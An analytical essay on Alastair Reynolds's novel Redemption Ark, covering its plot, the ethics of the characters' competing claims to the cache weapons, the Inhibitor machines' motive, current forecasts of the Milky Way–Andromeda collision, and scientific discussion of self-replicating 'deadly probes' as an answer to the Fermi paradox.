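# Alastair Reynolds's Redemption Ark and the Inhibitors, machines that exterminate spacefaring species

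## The novel and the Conjoiners' plan to escape

*Redemption Ark* is a science fiction novel by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. In it, ancient machines called the Inhibitors, or wolves, begin to exterminate humanity, and the few people who know of the threat spend much of the book fighting one another over a store of weapons. Gollancz published the British hardback on 27 June 2002, and Ace published the American edition in June 2003. Some reference pages give the date as 31 December 2002, which can't be right, because Author Wars' *Redemption Ark* lists a review by Jonathan Strahan in the July 2002 issue of the magazine *Locus*. The novel is the second in the Inhibitor sequence, between *Revelation Space* (2000) and *Absolution Gap* (2003), and Reynolds added a fourth, *Inhibitor Phase*, in 2021. *Chasm City* (2001) shares the setting but is outside the main story.

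Reynolds worked as an astronomer at a European Space Agency research centre until 2004, and his books follow physics more strictly than most space opera, keeping starships below the speed of light. In the interview *Alastair Reynolds*, he told Knych that when he started out nobody else seemed to be writing galactic adventure under that limit. A voyage between neighbouring stars takes years or decades, the travellers sleep frozen, and news is old when it arrives. Reynolds's *revelation space universe timeline* puts eighteen years between one main character's decision to change sides and the battle that results.

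The Inhibitors are Reynolds's fictional answer to the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old enough that even slow ships could have crossed it many times, so an observer might expect to find alien civilisations or their traces, yet astronomers have found none. The podcast Stories From Space summarises the puzzle as "where are all the aliens". In the novels, the Inhibitors cull them. SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair* classes the Inhibitors as berserkers, machines that sustain themselves without their makers and seek out living or intelligent species to destroy. The term comes from Fred Saberhagen's stories. Reynolds doesn't seem to have believed in anything of the kind. In Locus' *Alastair Reynolds* (2003), an interview from the year after the book came out, he said he had come to think that humans are probably alone, and that the "AI revolution" interested him only passively.

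By the early 2600s, when the story opens, humanity has split into factions. Reynolds's *rs glossary* defines the Demarchists as people who use brain implants to run a participatory democracy in real time, and the Ultras as the permanent crews of starships. The Conjoiners use implants to link their minds. In 2510 a nanotechnological virus, the Melding Plague, wrecked the rich Demarchist civilisation around the planet Yellowstone, and since 2551 Demarchists and Conjoiners have been at war there. The Conjoiners, the strongest human faction, are winning. They learn of the Inhibitors half a century into this war with their main rival, which partly explains why they don't think of sharing the news.

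### How linked minds keep secrets

Every Conjoiner carries a net of tiny machines in the skull that copies the structure of the brain and speeds up its work. According to the fan-run Revelation Space Wiki, the implants generate fields through which Conjoiners pass thoughts to one another, and most no longer bother to speak aloud. They keep their own personalities and quarrel about many things, but most feel uneasy or worse when cut off from the others.

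Frightened outsiders call the Conjoiners a "hive mind." In the opening chapter, reprinted in BingeBooks' *Redemption Ark*, the freighter pilot Antoinette Bax has a recurring nightmare in which Conjoiners open her skull and fill it with implants. She knows the Demarchists planted the dream as propaganda, but she still thinks only its details are exaggerated.

The Conjoiners have linked minds and, in theory, make decisions together as equals. But war led them to set up a Closed Council to handle military secrets, and within it a smaller Inner Sanctum. Skade, a Conjoiner who belongs to both, says she also answers to a higher body, the Night Council.

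The opening chapters show how she keeps a secret among telepaths. She has hidden experimental machinery inside a warship that she shares with her colleagues. The hatches leading to it open only for her, the corridor's monitoring systems ignore her when she climbs out, and she stores the test results in a sealed partition of her own memory. The telepathic link is meant to open everyone's mind to everyone else, but she can see past the barriers in other people's heads while hiding her own thoughts. SciFi Mind's *Redemption Ark by Alastair Reynolds* adds that she sometimes tampers with their memories.

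Nevil Clavain is hard for her to read. Born on Earth in 2145, he fought against the first Conjoiners on Mars and then joined them, but he never accepted the full set of implants. He later compares an attack on his old hardware to hacking "a clockwork calculator".

Skade is directed by a voice in her head that she takes to be the Night Council, but the Revelation Space Wiki points to hints in the novel that no such council exists. The voice may belong to the Mademoiselle, an alien-connected intruder that entered Skade's mind during a raid on Chasm City, the capital of Yellowstone. If so, the decision to abandon most of humanity came from outside Conjoiner society, and ordinary Conjoiners have no way to find out. That would be a serious objection to how the plan was made, but it wouldn't show that the plan is wrong, since the Mademoiselle could still be right about the odds.

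### The hidden fleet

The warning came from Galiana, who founded the Conjoiners. Her experiments in Exordium, a secret project that tried to receive signals from the future, gave her a vision of the wolves destroying human civilisation. In 2415 she left with Clavain on a deep-space expedition to find a new home. He came back in 2582. Her ship returned only in 2605, with the crew dead and Galiana alive but controlled by the Inhibitors, which had entered her mind while she was frozen. She asked Skade to kill her. Skade instead froze her again, hoping for a later cure, and ten years later Clavain still did not know whether she was alive.

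Acting on what Skade had learned from Galiana, the Night Council ordered her to prepare to evacuate the Conjoiners from their home, a hollow asteroid called the Mother Nest, to a remote part of the galaxy. The Conjoiners were already building a new fleet in secret inside a comet.

She also wanted the cache weapons. The Conjoiners had built these in their early days and then, according to Olson's review *Redemption Ark*, judged them so dangerous that they suppressed the knowledge of how to make them. They hid the weapons in case they needed them one day. Ultras got hold of the cache, and it ended up aboard a starship called *Nostalgia for Infinity* near the planet Resurgam. During *Revelation Space*, an officer of that ship, Ilia Volyova, switched some of the weapons on, and the Conjoiners traced them. Olson counts 36 weapons, while the reader mburnamfink, in a review of *Redemption Ark*,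 counts 40. Reynolds admits in *rs universe* that he never kept a master file for the series and that contradictions are almost unavoidable.

Skade needed Clavain, the Conjoiners' best soldier, to fetch the weapons. In 2615 she and her allies talked him into joining the Closed Council, which he had avoided for years, and she took him to see the fleet. She told him that the ships and weapons would defend humanity. He concluded that the Conjoiners meant to leave and let everyone else die, and he defected at once. As he tore his small ship loose from the comet, a snapping tether cut Skade in two. She survived as a head on a mechanical body, and now wanted revenge as well as the weapons.

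Clavain guessed the Conjoiners' plan correctly, but he had no proof. He based his guess on a hidden shipyard, his government's years of lying to him, and his sense of how generals plan. SciFi Mind quotes his fear that he is "acting on the paranoid delusions of an old, old man". Publishers Weekly's *Redemption Ark* states as fact that the Conjoiners do not believe they can beat the Inhibitors, so they intend to flee and let the machines wipe out everyone else.

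### Three claims on the cache weapons

Clavain warned the Demarchists, found allies around Yellowstone and raced Skade to Resurgam. By then, Volyova had the weapons. She and her partner, Ana Khouri, had seen the Inhibitors at work in Resurgam's system and were trying to move the planet's 200,000 people onto *Nostalgia for Infinity* before the machines could finish. Skade wanted the weapons to cover a retreat, Clavain wanted them to defend the whole species, and Volyova wanted to fire them immediately to give the evacuation more time.

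Skade's position deserves more consideration than it usually gets. If no stand against the Inhibitors can succeed, escaping with a few people saves those few, while staying to fight for everyone, though fairer, saves no one. Secrecy also makes sense, because an enemy who learned of the fleet could attack the shipyard or try to seize the ships.

How hopeless the war must be to justify fleeing depends on how we value the outcomes. Suppose the fleet carries *n* people out of a total of *N* and escapes with probability *q*, while a united defence would succeed with probability *p*. If we count lives saved, fleeing is better than fighting only if *qn* is greater than *pN*. For illustration, if the fleet holds one person in a thousand and is certain to escape, a defence with a chance of just over 0.1% is already better. Skade's case is much stronger if the survival of the species matters far more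 than the number of people who live. Then *n* and *N* more or less drop out, and she should run whenever escape is likelier than victory. Her case depends heavily on this second view, which reasonable people do hold.

Skade's plan still has two problems. SciFi Mind describes the Inhibitors as planted throughout the galaxy, so there may be nowhere to run, and *q* may be small too. Skade also wants to take the best weapons away from the people she leaves behind. A captain who fills the only lifeboat and rows off has failed to rescue the rest, which may be forgivable if there was no room, but Skade would also be removing their best means of defence. The argument for saving a few supports sending the fleet, but it supports taking the weapons only if they improve the fleet's chances by more than their loss reduces everyone else's. If everyone else is doomed anyway, it isn't clear why a sure escape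 should need the weapons.

Clavain argues that nobody has yet shown the war to be lost, and that one faction's secret committee shouldn't choose on behalf of the whole species. He would keep the weapons for a long fight rather than use them up in the first battle. But to save them for humanity at large, he must take them from 200,000 people who are in danger now. This looks a good deal like what he condemned in Skade, except that he favours a larger group. He can reply that the weapons won't save Resurgam in any case, but Skade would say that they won't save the human race either.

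Volyova has the most straightforward claim to the weapons. She already has them, the danger she faces is certain and close, and the people she wants to save are nearby. She doesn't need to defeat the Inhibitors, because each day she delays them lets more shuttles leave the ground. But she might use up the only serious weapons humans possess and achieve nothing.

Clavain first tried to negotiate for the weapons, sending a software simulation of himself ahead by laser, but Volyova refused, saying that her need was greater than his. When his ship arrived, he attacked with a boarding party of hyperpigs (pig-human hybrids with human intelligence) and captured *Nostalgia for Infinity* during the evacuation. The two sides came to terms only after that. His people joined the rescue, which Bax's freighter helped speed up, and all but about 40,000 of the colonists escaped. Volyova, dying of her injuries,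 took half the remaining weapons for a last attack on the Inhibitors, but it had no effect.

They could have agreed to that settlement from the start, dividing the weapons and sharing the work of the evacuation, but they had no reason to believe each other. Volyova could see that once Clavain had the weapons, his own argument would give him reason to leave with them, whatever his simulation had promised. Clavain had reasoned the same way about Skade inside the comet. When each party puts a different group of people first, each can work out when the others would break their word, and being honest about their aims makes the suspicion worse.

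The distance also meant that Clavain committed to the voyage years before he could know what was happening at Resurgam. By the time he arrived, Volyova had no time left to build trust.

Kara.Reviews' *Review of Redemption Ark* interprets the book as being about whether humanity will ever be mature enough to save itself from threats to the species. Immaturity explains much of the damage, including Skade's revenge and the feuds in the Closed Council, but it doesn't explain the battle between Clavain and Volyova, who both know the facts and are trying to save other people at great risk to themselves.

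### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Publishers Weekly placed Reynolds among the leaders of a revival in scientifically minded space opera, and the magazine *Chronicle* named it the best science fiction novel of 2002. Kara.Reviews criticized its length and its characters' repeated explanations of the Inhibitors to one another, and mburnamfink gave it four stars but objected to its structure. Olson recommended it highly, but his biggest reservation was that the Inhibitors' motive, once revealed, seemed too trivial to justify what they do.

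## How the Inhibitors destroy Resurgam, and why

Resurgam orbits the star Delta Pavonis. A million years before humans arrived, it was home to the Amarantin, a bird-like species that the Inhibitors wiped out. The human colony grew out of an archaeological expedition led by Dan Sylveste, who became obsessed with what had killed the Amarantin.

Sylveste found out by setting off the same alarm. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Revelation Space* explains that the Inhibitors left curiosities near star systems where life might arise. A species with spaceships would go to look, and its visit would alert the machines. Sylveste entered one of these traps in the 2560s, at the end of the first novel. A few Amarantin had survived in hiding, and according to a reader's notes on the series, *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)*, they tricked him into entering it to find out whether the machines still worked.

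Sylveste's visit brought the Inhibitors to Resurgam, though Publishers Weekly blames the Conjoiners' space exploration. That is partly fair, since Galiana's ship did meet the Inhibitors in deep space, and the Conjoiners stopped building starship engines after learning that the machines could detect them.

### The attack on the star

The Inhibitors first took apart several small rocky worlds (some summaries call them moons, others planets) and moved the pieces towards Roc, the system's gas giant. They then harvested Roc and built a weapon from its matter. Volyova and Khouri watched the construction without knowing what it was for, though they came to suspect that the target was the star.

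The Inhibitors' weapon bored through the outer layers of Delta Pavonis and exposed the core, where fusion takes place. Normally a star's outer layers absorb the core's energy and pass it outwards slowly, so the light that leaves the surface is fairly mild. The centre of a star like the Sun is at about 15 million degrees, and matter that hot radiates tens of trillions of times as much energy per square metre as the surface does, so even a narrow shaft pointing at a planet would burn it. The radiation killed everything on Resurgam and charred the planet.

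The weapon is an extravagant way to kill 200,000 people, especially for machines that can also work on a small scale. SciFi Mind describes them as small black cubes that join into larger units for particular jobs. Near Resurgam they surrounded a shuttle and searched the minds of the two people inside. Reynolds may have wanted the spectacle, but within the story the most likely reason is thoroughness, because some of the Amarantin had escaped the last extermination. However, the weapon took a long time to build, and the colonists used that time to leave.

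### The evacuation

Resurgam's government had banned space travel and denied there was a threat. Khouri worked inside it under a false identity, as an official known as the Inquisitor, and recruited Thorn, a wanted dissident who was already trying to get people off the planet. Volyova had to win over John Brannigan, the captain of *Nostalgia for Infinity*. The Melding Plague had fused his mind and body with the ship, so nobody could use it without his consent. He felt deep guilt over a murder he had committed long before, and she persuaded him that carrying the colonists would help make up for it, which is where the novel gets its title. Later he tried to kill himself by turning a cache weapon on the ship, and the attempt fatally injured Volyova.

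Only a few thousand people had left the planet when the machines closed in on the star and Volyova had to start using the weapons. Most of the rescue came after that. Plot summaries tend to be worded so loosely that a reader could take 40,000 for the number of survivors, but the most likely meaning is that about 160,000 of the planet's 200,000 people escaped and 40,000 died.

Volyova's last attack, made in Bax's freighter, failed. This is bad news for Clavain, whose plan depends on the half of the weapons that she left behind. She attacked late, alone and in a hurry, so her failure doesn't prove that the weapons can't stop the Inhibitors, but nothing else in the battle suggests that they could.

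Most of the colonists gained 24 years at best. They settled in 2651 on an ocean world, later named Ararat. According to the Revelation Space Wiki, the Inhibitors found them in 2675 and the ship escaped with only a fraction of its people. Debris from a shattered moon probably killed the rest.

### The Dawn War and the plan for the galaxy

Reynolds revealed the Inhibitors' motive in stages. In *Revelation Space* they are survivors of the Dawn War, an ancient conflict over resources that destroyed most of the galaxy's civilisations, and they kill spacefaring species to prevent another such war. Kara.Reviews felt this left their motive unexplained, and guessed that they might be protecting younger species, which would die as bystanders in any new war fought with star clusters as weapons.

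*Redemption Ark* gives a fuller history. *Absolution Gap* dates the war to about a billion years ago and traces the builders through three stages. They began as "organic, spined, warm-blooded land-dwellers with bicameral minds", became a hybrid of flesh and machine, and ended as entirely machine, so the Inhibitors are their successors as well as their tools.

The builders also worked out that the Milky Way would collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about three billion years. They expected the collision to do great harm to life, but thought that moving stars and planets out of danger could limit the damage. They believed this would require following a single plan for an enormous time, and the Dawn War had convinced them that independent civilisations would never do so. The machines would therefore move the stars and planets themselves, and would confine intelligent life to its home planets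 or systems until the collision was over.

The Inhibitors are not opposed to life itself, and they leave a species alone until it becomes spacefaring. They see themselves as more like gamekeepers than hunters.

It is unclear how much of this the Inhibitors understand. SciFi Mind calls them "semi-sentient". A 2007 copy of a Wikipedia list classes them as nonsentient but notes that some readers would call them "postintelligent". The blog SelfAwarePatterns calls them self-replicating robots and "AI entities", which doesn't settle whether they are conscious.

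These descriptions may fit the machines at different times. A lure that waits a million years for a visitor needs no mind. Dismantling a planet takes planning, though perhaps no awareness. When the machines speak through Galiana, they explain their purpose and ask Clavain to stand down, and Reynolds writes several short passages from their point of view. There he treats them as thinking beings, whether or not they feel anything.

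### Why they have become more brutal

The Inhibitors have declined, and now notice new civilisations later than they once did. When a species has only just left its planet, the machines can push it back without killing everyone, because it is all in one place. Once it has settled a dozen systems, they have to kill everyone, because any group they miss can start again. Humans had been living around other stars for centuries before Sylveste entered the trap. Clavain suspects that the machines' extreme brutality is a symptom of this decline, and that their builders never meant them to be so destructive.

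The Inhibitors' record supports him. Some Amarantin escaped, and *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)* lists other species that survive by hiding between the stars, including one hundreds of millions of years old. SelfAwarePatterns, writing about the fourth novel, says the machines can detect almost anything warmer than the background glow left by the Big Bang. With senses that good, they should not have missed human starships for so long. Perhaps most of them are dormant until something wakes them. If so, a fault in the alarms would matter more than how good their senses are.

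### The machines' argument and Clavain's refusal

Clavain hears the case for all this from the Inhibitors in Galiana's mind. With him is Felka, a Conjoiner who he thinks may be his daughter. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In about three billion years the Milky Way and Andromeda will collide, and if nobody manages the collision it will do terrible damage to life in both.
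2. Managing it means moving stars and planets under a single plan.
3. Independent spacefaring species will not cooperate on such a plan, and may wreck it by fighting.
4. The Inhibitors can carry out the plan if they keep other species from spreading.
5. It is right to destroy some species now if far more life survives later as a result.
6. So the Inhibitors should go on suppressing spacefaring species, and humanity should stop resisting.

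Kara.Reviews thinks this makes a lot of sense from a certain point of view, and finds it chilling that selfishly surviving now might cause extinction later. It emphasizes the word "might".

Clavain refuses because he isn't convinced that the catastrophe is coming, and because he thinks the machines' decline gives humanity a chance that earlier species never had. Only the first reason is an objection to the argument, since the second shows only that resistance might work. If the machines were right, their weakness would be a disaster for everyone, and a decent person would want to help them.

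But he could make more of the machines' decline, since it seems to weaken the fourth premise. The machines have been at work for about a billion years and have three billion to go. If they already miss whole civilisations, they will probably miss many more, and by the time of the collision the galaxy may be full of the uncooperative species they were supposed to prevent.

The third is doubtful too. It rests on one war over resources, among species that, as far as the novel tells us, had no common danger to unite them. The Inhibitors could announce the problem and give everyone three billion years to prepare, or they could wait and start the killing much nearer the time. They would presumably answer that they can't stop a civilisation that has had a long head start, and their difficulty with humanity suggests they have a point.

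Reynolds later gives the Inhibitors' reasoning some support. In the far future of the series, rogue machines called greenfly, probably made by humans, break up inhabited solar systems against the inhabitants' wishes. They can apparently spread only because the Inhibitors no longer suppress them. This shows that a free civilisation can do damage on the scale the Inhibitors fear, but not that exterminating all such civilisations is the only remedy.

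### Will the galaxies collide?

Astronomers can help with Clavain's doubt about the catastrophe. They have known for over a century that Andromeda is approaching, but when Reynolds wrote the book they couldn't measure its sideways motion, which determines whether it will hit the Milky Way or pass by. Three billion years was a reasonable figure for the time. Five years after the novel came out, Centauri Dreams' *A Galactic Collision, and the Sun's Future* (2007) reported an estimate by astronomers T.J. Cox and Avi Loeb that the first close pass would come in two billion years and the full merger about three billion years after that.

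In 2012 astronomers used the Hubble Space Telescope to measure Andromeda's sideways motion and found it so small that a merger with the Milky Way seemed almost certain. That became the textbook view until *Apocalypse When?* (Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Astronomy* in June 2025) challenged it. Earlier forecasts had mostly used the single most likely set of measurements. Sawala's team drew the galaxies' positions, speeds and masses at random from within their margins of error and simulated 50,000 futures, each covering ten billion years. The galaxies merged in only about half of them.

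Two smaller galaxies strongly affect the odds of a merger. With only the Milky Way and Andromeda in the model, slightly under half of the runs ended in one. Adding M33, a companion of Andromeda, raised the figure to about two thirds. Adding the Large Magellanic Cloud, a companion of the Milky Way, without M33 cut it to a little over one third, because the Cloud pulls our galaxy sideways. With all four included, just over 50% of runs ended in a merger, and the median time to merger in those runs was 7.6 billion years. ESA's *Hubble and Gaia revisit fate of our galaxy* (2025) put the chance of a head-on collision within four to five billion years at around 2%.

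The estimated odds of a merger have since risen again. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, used much the same model with corrected measurements from Gaia, a European spacecraft that maps the stars. They put Andromeda's sideways speed at about 47 kilometres per second, compared with the 76 used by Sawala's team. This raised the chance of a merger within ten billion years to 90%, with a first close pass in about 5.3 billion years and a median merger time of 6.5 billion. With the new measurements, the Large Magellanic Cloud makes a merger more likely, because they tilt the plane in which the two big galaxies move. Wu, Huang and colleagues still call the result inconclusive, because the probability ranges from about 65% to 100% within the plausible error in Andromeda's motion. They estimate that settling the question would take measurements three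 to four times as precise.

The Inhibitors are probably right that a collision is coming but wrong about its date by about two billion years. They should have been more accurate, since anyone who can watch a galaxy for a million years can measure its sideways motion far more precisely than Gaia can.

### Would a collision harm life?

The claim that the collision would be terrible for life is the weaker half of the first premise. Galaxies are mostly empty. The nearest star to the Sun is about 30 million times the Sun's width away, so two galaxies can pass through each other and hardly any of their stars will touch. Planets would stay in orbit around their stars while the stars took new paths through the merged galaxy.

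A merger of the two galaxies would pose some danger to life. ESA expects a burst of star formation and many exploding stars, and says that the Sun might end up on a different orbit. Universe Today's *Did the Hubble Just Cancel the Milky Way-Andromeda Collision?* adds that some stars would probably leave the new galaxy. An exploding star could devastate life on nearby planets, but a planet whose star drifts out of the galaxy would still have its star. The Sun's slow warming will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, long before any merger.

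A merger might be good for life. It would probably turn the two spirals into one elliptical galaxy, a rounder system without spiral arms. *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy* (2018) describes research suggesting that giant elliptical galaxies rich in heavy elements, with at least twice the Milky Way's mass, could hold thousands of times as many habitable planets as ours does. The estimates Sawala's team used put the combined mass of the Milky Way and Andromeda at a little over twice the Milky Way's, but the team expects the merged galaxy to be an elliptical of only intermediate mass, so it wouldn't be in the same class. Nobody can say with confidence how well it would support life, and the 2018 work warns against extrapolating that far.

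Olson's complaint that the motive is too trivial for the crime therefore has some scientific support. The Inhibitors' plan is certain to destroy nearly every spacefaring civilisation for four billion years. It does good only if the collision happens, is far worse for life than astronomers expect, and causes harm that the failing machines can prevent. The machines could reply that even a small chance of losing all life forever outweighs any number of species now. To justify her plan, Skade must similarly disregard how many people die and consider only whether something survives. But she had good evidence that the Inhibitors were coming, whereas they are killing to prevent a catastrophe that would probably leave most living worlds unharmed.

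## Whether machines like the Inhibitors could explain the absence of aliens

Machines like the Inhibitors could explain the Fermi paradox as long as they killed effectively, even if their reasons for killing were poor. Scientists have discussed killer machines as a possible explanation since at least the early 1980s, and science fiction writers had the idea earlier.

### From Saberhagen to "deadly probes"

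Saberhagen was publishing berserker stories by 1963, when the second one appeared, according to *Berserker (novel series)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. His machines are weapons from a war between two alien races. They wiped out both sides and went on killing. SF Encyclopedia lists forerunners from 1948, when Arthur C. Clarke imagined a disembodied artificial mind that could not tolerate life or matter, and Theodore Sturgeon wrote about a doomsday ship left over from an ancient interstellar war. In 1977 Gregory Benford began a series of novels about hostile machine intelligences.

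The physicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the scientific debate in *The Great Silence* (1983). One explanation he considered was berserkers, which he called "deadly probes". In his essay *Xenology* he calls this a "dreadful idea" and points out that a single civilisation could make life rare by accidentally releasing such a machine. The Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox* (2011) carried his comment that a "Darwinian" explanation of the silence, which was attracting attention that year, had been around for "a boringly long time".

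### One cause instead of many

The astronomer Milan Ćirković set out the timescales in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). A civilisation would need between 1 million and 100 million years to cross the galaxy, in person or by machine. Earth is 4.46 billion years old, and the galaxy's Earth-like planets are on average about 1.9 billion years older. That difference is about nineteen times as long as the slowest crossing would take.

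Ćirković then favours explanations that rely on a small number of independent causes, a rule he takes from Brin and calls non-exclusivity. The idea that civilisations blow themselves up soon after they discover nuclear weapons does badly by this rule. It would have to happen to all of them, on planets that have no contact with one another, because a single survivor could still fill the galaxy. The popular idea that aliens are leaving us alone, as if in a zoo, also does badly, since every alien society would have to keep to the same policy.

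A single set of killer machines could explain the absence of aliens whatever the politics and technology of later civilisations, because it could kill them all. Only the first civilisation, or one of the first, would have to build the machines. Ćirković suggests that their makers could intend them to kill, or that a copying error could make a harmless self-replicating probe deadly and be passed on to its descendants. He reports that deadly probes were one of only two explanations Brin found that fit both the observations and the rule that an explanation must apply to every civilisation.

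Ćirković names Reynolds, along with Saberhagen and Benford, as a novelist who has used the hypothesis. He cites *Revelation Space* but dates it to 2002, the year *Redemption Ark* was published, so readers going by the year alone could confuse the two. He also cites *Century Rain* (2004), a Reynolds novel outside the Inhibitor series, for a different idea, the "planetarium" hypothesis, in which a powerful civilisation fakes the sky we see.

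His own favourite explanation also has few causes. Gamma-ray bursts, enormous stellar explosions, might once have sterilised much of the galaxy often enough to keep resetting evolution everywhere. He prefers this because astronomers understand roughly how such a mechanism would work, whereas nobody knows how deadly probes would behave. But Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that no known natural mechanism covers the whole galaxy. An outburst from the black hole at its centre, for example, acts over only about ten thousand light years. Machines avoid this objection because they can travel and search everywhere.

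### How far a species gets before the machines arrive

Whether the machines could keep the galaxy empty depends on how soon they notice a new species. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the novel. Suppose the nearest sentinel is *D* light years from a species' home when its first starship leaves. Light from the launch takes *D* years to reach the sentinel, and machines flying at 0.9 of the speed of light take another *D*/0.9 years to get back. If the species spreads at 0.1 of the speed of light, then by the time they arrive it has reached a distance of

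0.1 × (*D* + *D*/0.9) ≈ 0.21*D* light years.

The table is based on one star per 250 cubic light years, roughly the density near the Sun. Its middle row adds a sentinel that is close by but takes 300 years to react.

| Distance to sentinel | Delay in reacting | Machines arrive after | Species has spread | Stars in that region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 light years | none | 106 years | 11 light years | about 20 |
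| 50 light years | 300 years | 406 years | 41 light years | about 1,100 |
| 1,000 light years | none | 2,111 years | 211 light years | about 160,000 |

Settlers would skip many of these stars, so the last column is an upper limit. A lower density wouldn't change the numbers much. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, assumes about 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, which would cut the top row to about 12 and the bottom row to about 94,000.

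The number of stars a species can settle grows with the cube of the time it spends spreading, and the machines must find every settlement to exterminate the species. If they have a one in a thousand chance of overlooking any given settlement, they succeed 98% of the time against 20 settlements and about a third of the time against 1,100. Against 160,000, they have no realistic chance.

This is why late detection matters so much in *Redemption Ark*, where humans had a head start of centuries. If a sentinel stays dormant for 300 years, the Inhibitors' task grows from about the size shown in the top row to fifty times that. On these figures, it is reasonable for Clavain to hope that humanity has a chance earlier species never had, even if his weapons are no use.

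The machines could improve their odds if they were spaced more closely. If the galaxy's disc is 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, it would take at least 15 million sentinels to put one within 50 light years of every star. Machines that copy themselves could easily make that many in a billion years.

### Why Earth is still here

If killer machines exist, they have left Earth alone for a very long time. How strongly this counts against their existence depends on what triggers an attack. Machines that attacked any living planet would have had billions of years to find ours, so our existence is strong evidence against them. Ćirković suggests that the machines might home in on radio signals. Humans have been broadcasting strongly for only about 90 years, so at the speeds used above, machines stationed more than about 43 light years away would not have arrived yet. The Inhibitors wait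 for a species to become spacefaring, and humans have not sent a ship to another star, so we would expect to be alive even if the Inhibitors existed. We would also expect to be alive in an empty galaxy, so our survival isn't evidence for the Inhibitors either.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models an "infection", meaning anything artificial that spreads by itself and leaves a region unable to produce observers like us. He argues that our existence does not rule out a universe full of such infections. Even if they had filled 99.9% of space, the remaining observers would all be living in the gaps and would find nothing odd about it.

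He gets a different answer from the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. Civilisations cause infections, so if infections are very rare, civilisations presumably are too. If infections are very common, they leave nowhere to live. The number of observers is greatest in between, when infections have filled about 63% of the universe.

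The Inhibitors don't fit this model, because they leave young species alive on their home planets. A galaxy under their control could contain many civilisations at about our stage and none more advanced. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption should find this scenario attractive, since it allows for both many observers and a silent sky. But Kipping warns that there is no agreed theory of how to reason from one's own existence, and it would be rash to believe in killer machines on this basis.

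### Hanson's complaint about Kent

The physicist Adrian Kent proposed a related explanation in a 2005 paper. He suggested that evolution favours species that keep quiet, because predators find the conspicuous ones. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *On Berserkers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that Kent offered only fragments of strategy and never described a situation that could last.

A predator that silences a noisy species gives itself away, because others will notice the silence and wonder who caused it. It could disguise the attack as self-destruction, but not many times in one neighbourhood. Even a timid species might attack a noisy neighbour to stop it drawing predators to the area. Kent asks why, if one predator stopped another from taking over the galaxy, the winner didn't then take it over.

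Hanson wanted a self-consistent equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each party does the best it can given what the others are doing. Without one, the situation Kent described might not last once somebody found it worthwhile to come out of hiding. Kent replied that the answer depends on too many unknowns, but Hanson thought we would learn something even from an inaccurate model. Sandberg and Armstrong's conference poster *Hunters in the dark* (2013) made a start with a game theory analysis of deadly probes.

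Reynolds's story avoids part of the problem by having one dominant predator. Hidden species stay hidden because the Inhibitors are stronger than all of them, so the story doesn't need a balance between rivals. Hanson also criticizes Kent on the grounds that inhabited planets aren't especially valuable to a conqueror, and that their inhabitants matter mainly as competitors for everything else. The story avoids this criticism too, because the Inhibitors aren't trying to take planets.

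But a winner that controlled the galaxy would normally be expected to use it. Hanson's objection therefore still applies, because the theory has to explain why the machines leave nearly every star untouched for a billion years. Reynolds's explanation depends on the Inhibitors' peculiar purpose, and a more ordinary conqueror would probably be visible.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that time on board runs about 10,000 times slower than outside. Travellers heading for Earth would see all of human history since hunting and gathering pass in less than a year, and they could hardly change course. They could meet a dangerous rival that hadn't existed when they set out, which gives them a strong reason to hide or to send killers ahead.

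*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that fear of berserkers could be enough to explain the absence of aliens. A civilisation might decide that visiting billions of similar stars would teach it little, and that releasing vast numbers of intelligent machines wasn't worth the danger. This explanation works even if no berserkers exist, but it fails Ćirković's test because every civilisation would have to be equally careful.

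### Copying errors over deep time

Machines that copy themselves for a billion years may not stay the same. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that they would soon stop working. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds a copy with worse tools, and the errors grow with each generation even if the software never changes. In his toy model, each generation loses 5% of its function, and a probe can't reproduce once it falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes get no further than 225 light years from home.

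Kowald acknowledges that the 5% figure is illustrative and that engineers could prevent the breakdown, as living cells do by copying accurately enough for errors to settle at a steady level. His main argument is that nobody would choose to, because greater accuracy makes probes bigger and slower to build, and makers who live for a few thousand years at most have no use for results that arrive much later. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects his conclusion, arguing that error correction can preserve the probes' instructions and stop the damage from building up.

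Neither of Kowald's reasons applies to the Inhibitors. Their builders were machines that planned billions of years ahead, so the builders had strong reason to devote resources to accuracy.

Gradual change in the machines' behavior is a greater danger to the Inhibitors' plan than breakdown. A sentinel that spent less effort on watching and more on making copies would leave more descendants, and after enough generations the galaxy might be full of machines that no longer followed the plan. To prevent this, the copying would have to preserve the machines' purpose as well as their tools for longer than animals have existed on Earth. The novel's Inhibitors have become less competent but have kept their purpose, which may be their least plausible trait.

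### Machines that hunt machines

Forgan tested what happens when some self-replicating probes mutate and start eating others. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life and let probes travel between them. At each star, leaving out the travel, the numbers of prey (*R*) and predators (*P*) change as follows:

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *cRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP*

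Prey multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the most the star can support, and predators eat them at rate *c*. Predators multiply only by eating prey, at rate *e*, and break down at rate *m*. The number of predators holds steady when the number of prey, *R*, equals *m*/*e*. With the values in Forgan's single-star test, that is about 1,000 prey at a star that could support 20,000.

So the predators remove most of the prey but can't remove all of it, because they starve when prey become scarce. In a run with very little traffic between stars, the whole network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, and many prey survived. In others, where conditions varied from star to star, the populations kept rising and falling. Since even one probe in the solar system would end the paradox, Forgan called the proposal "in effect not a solution at all".

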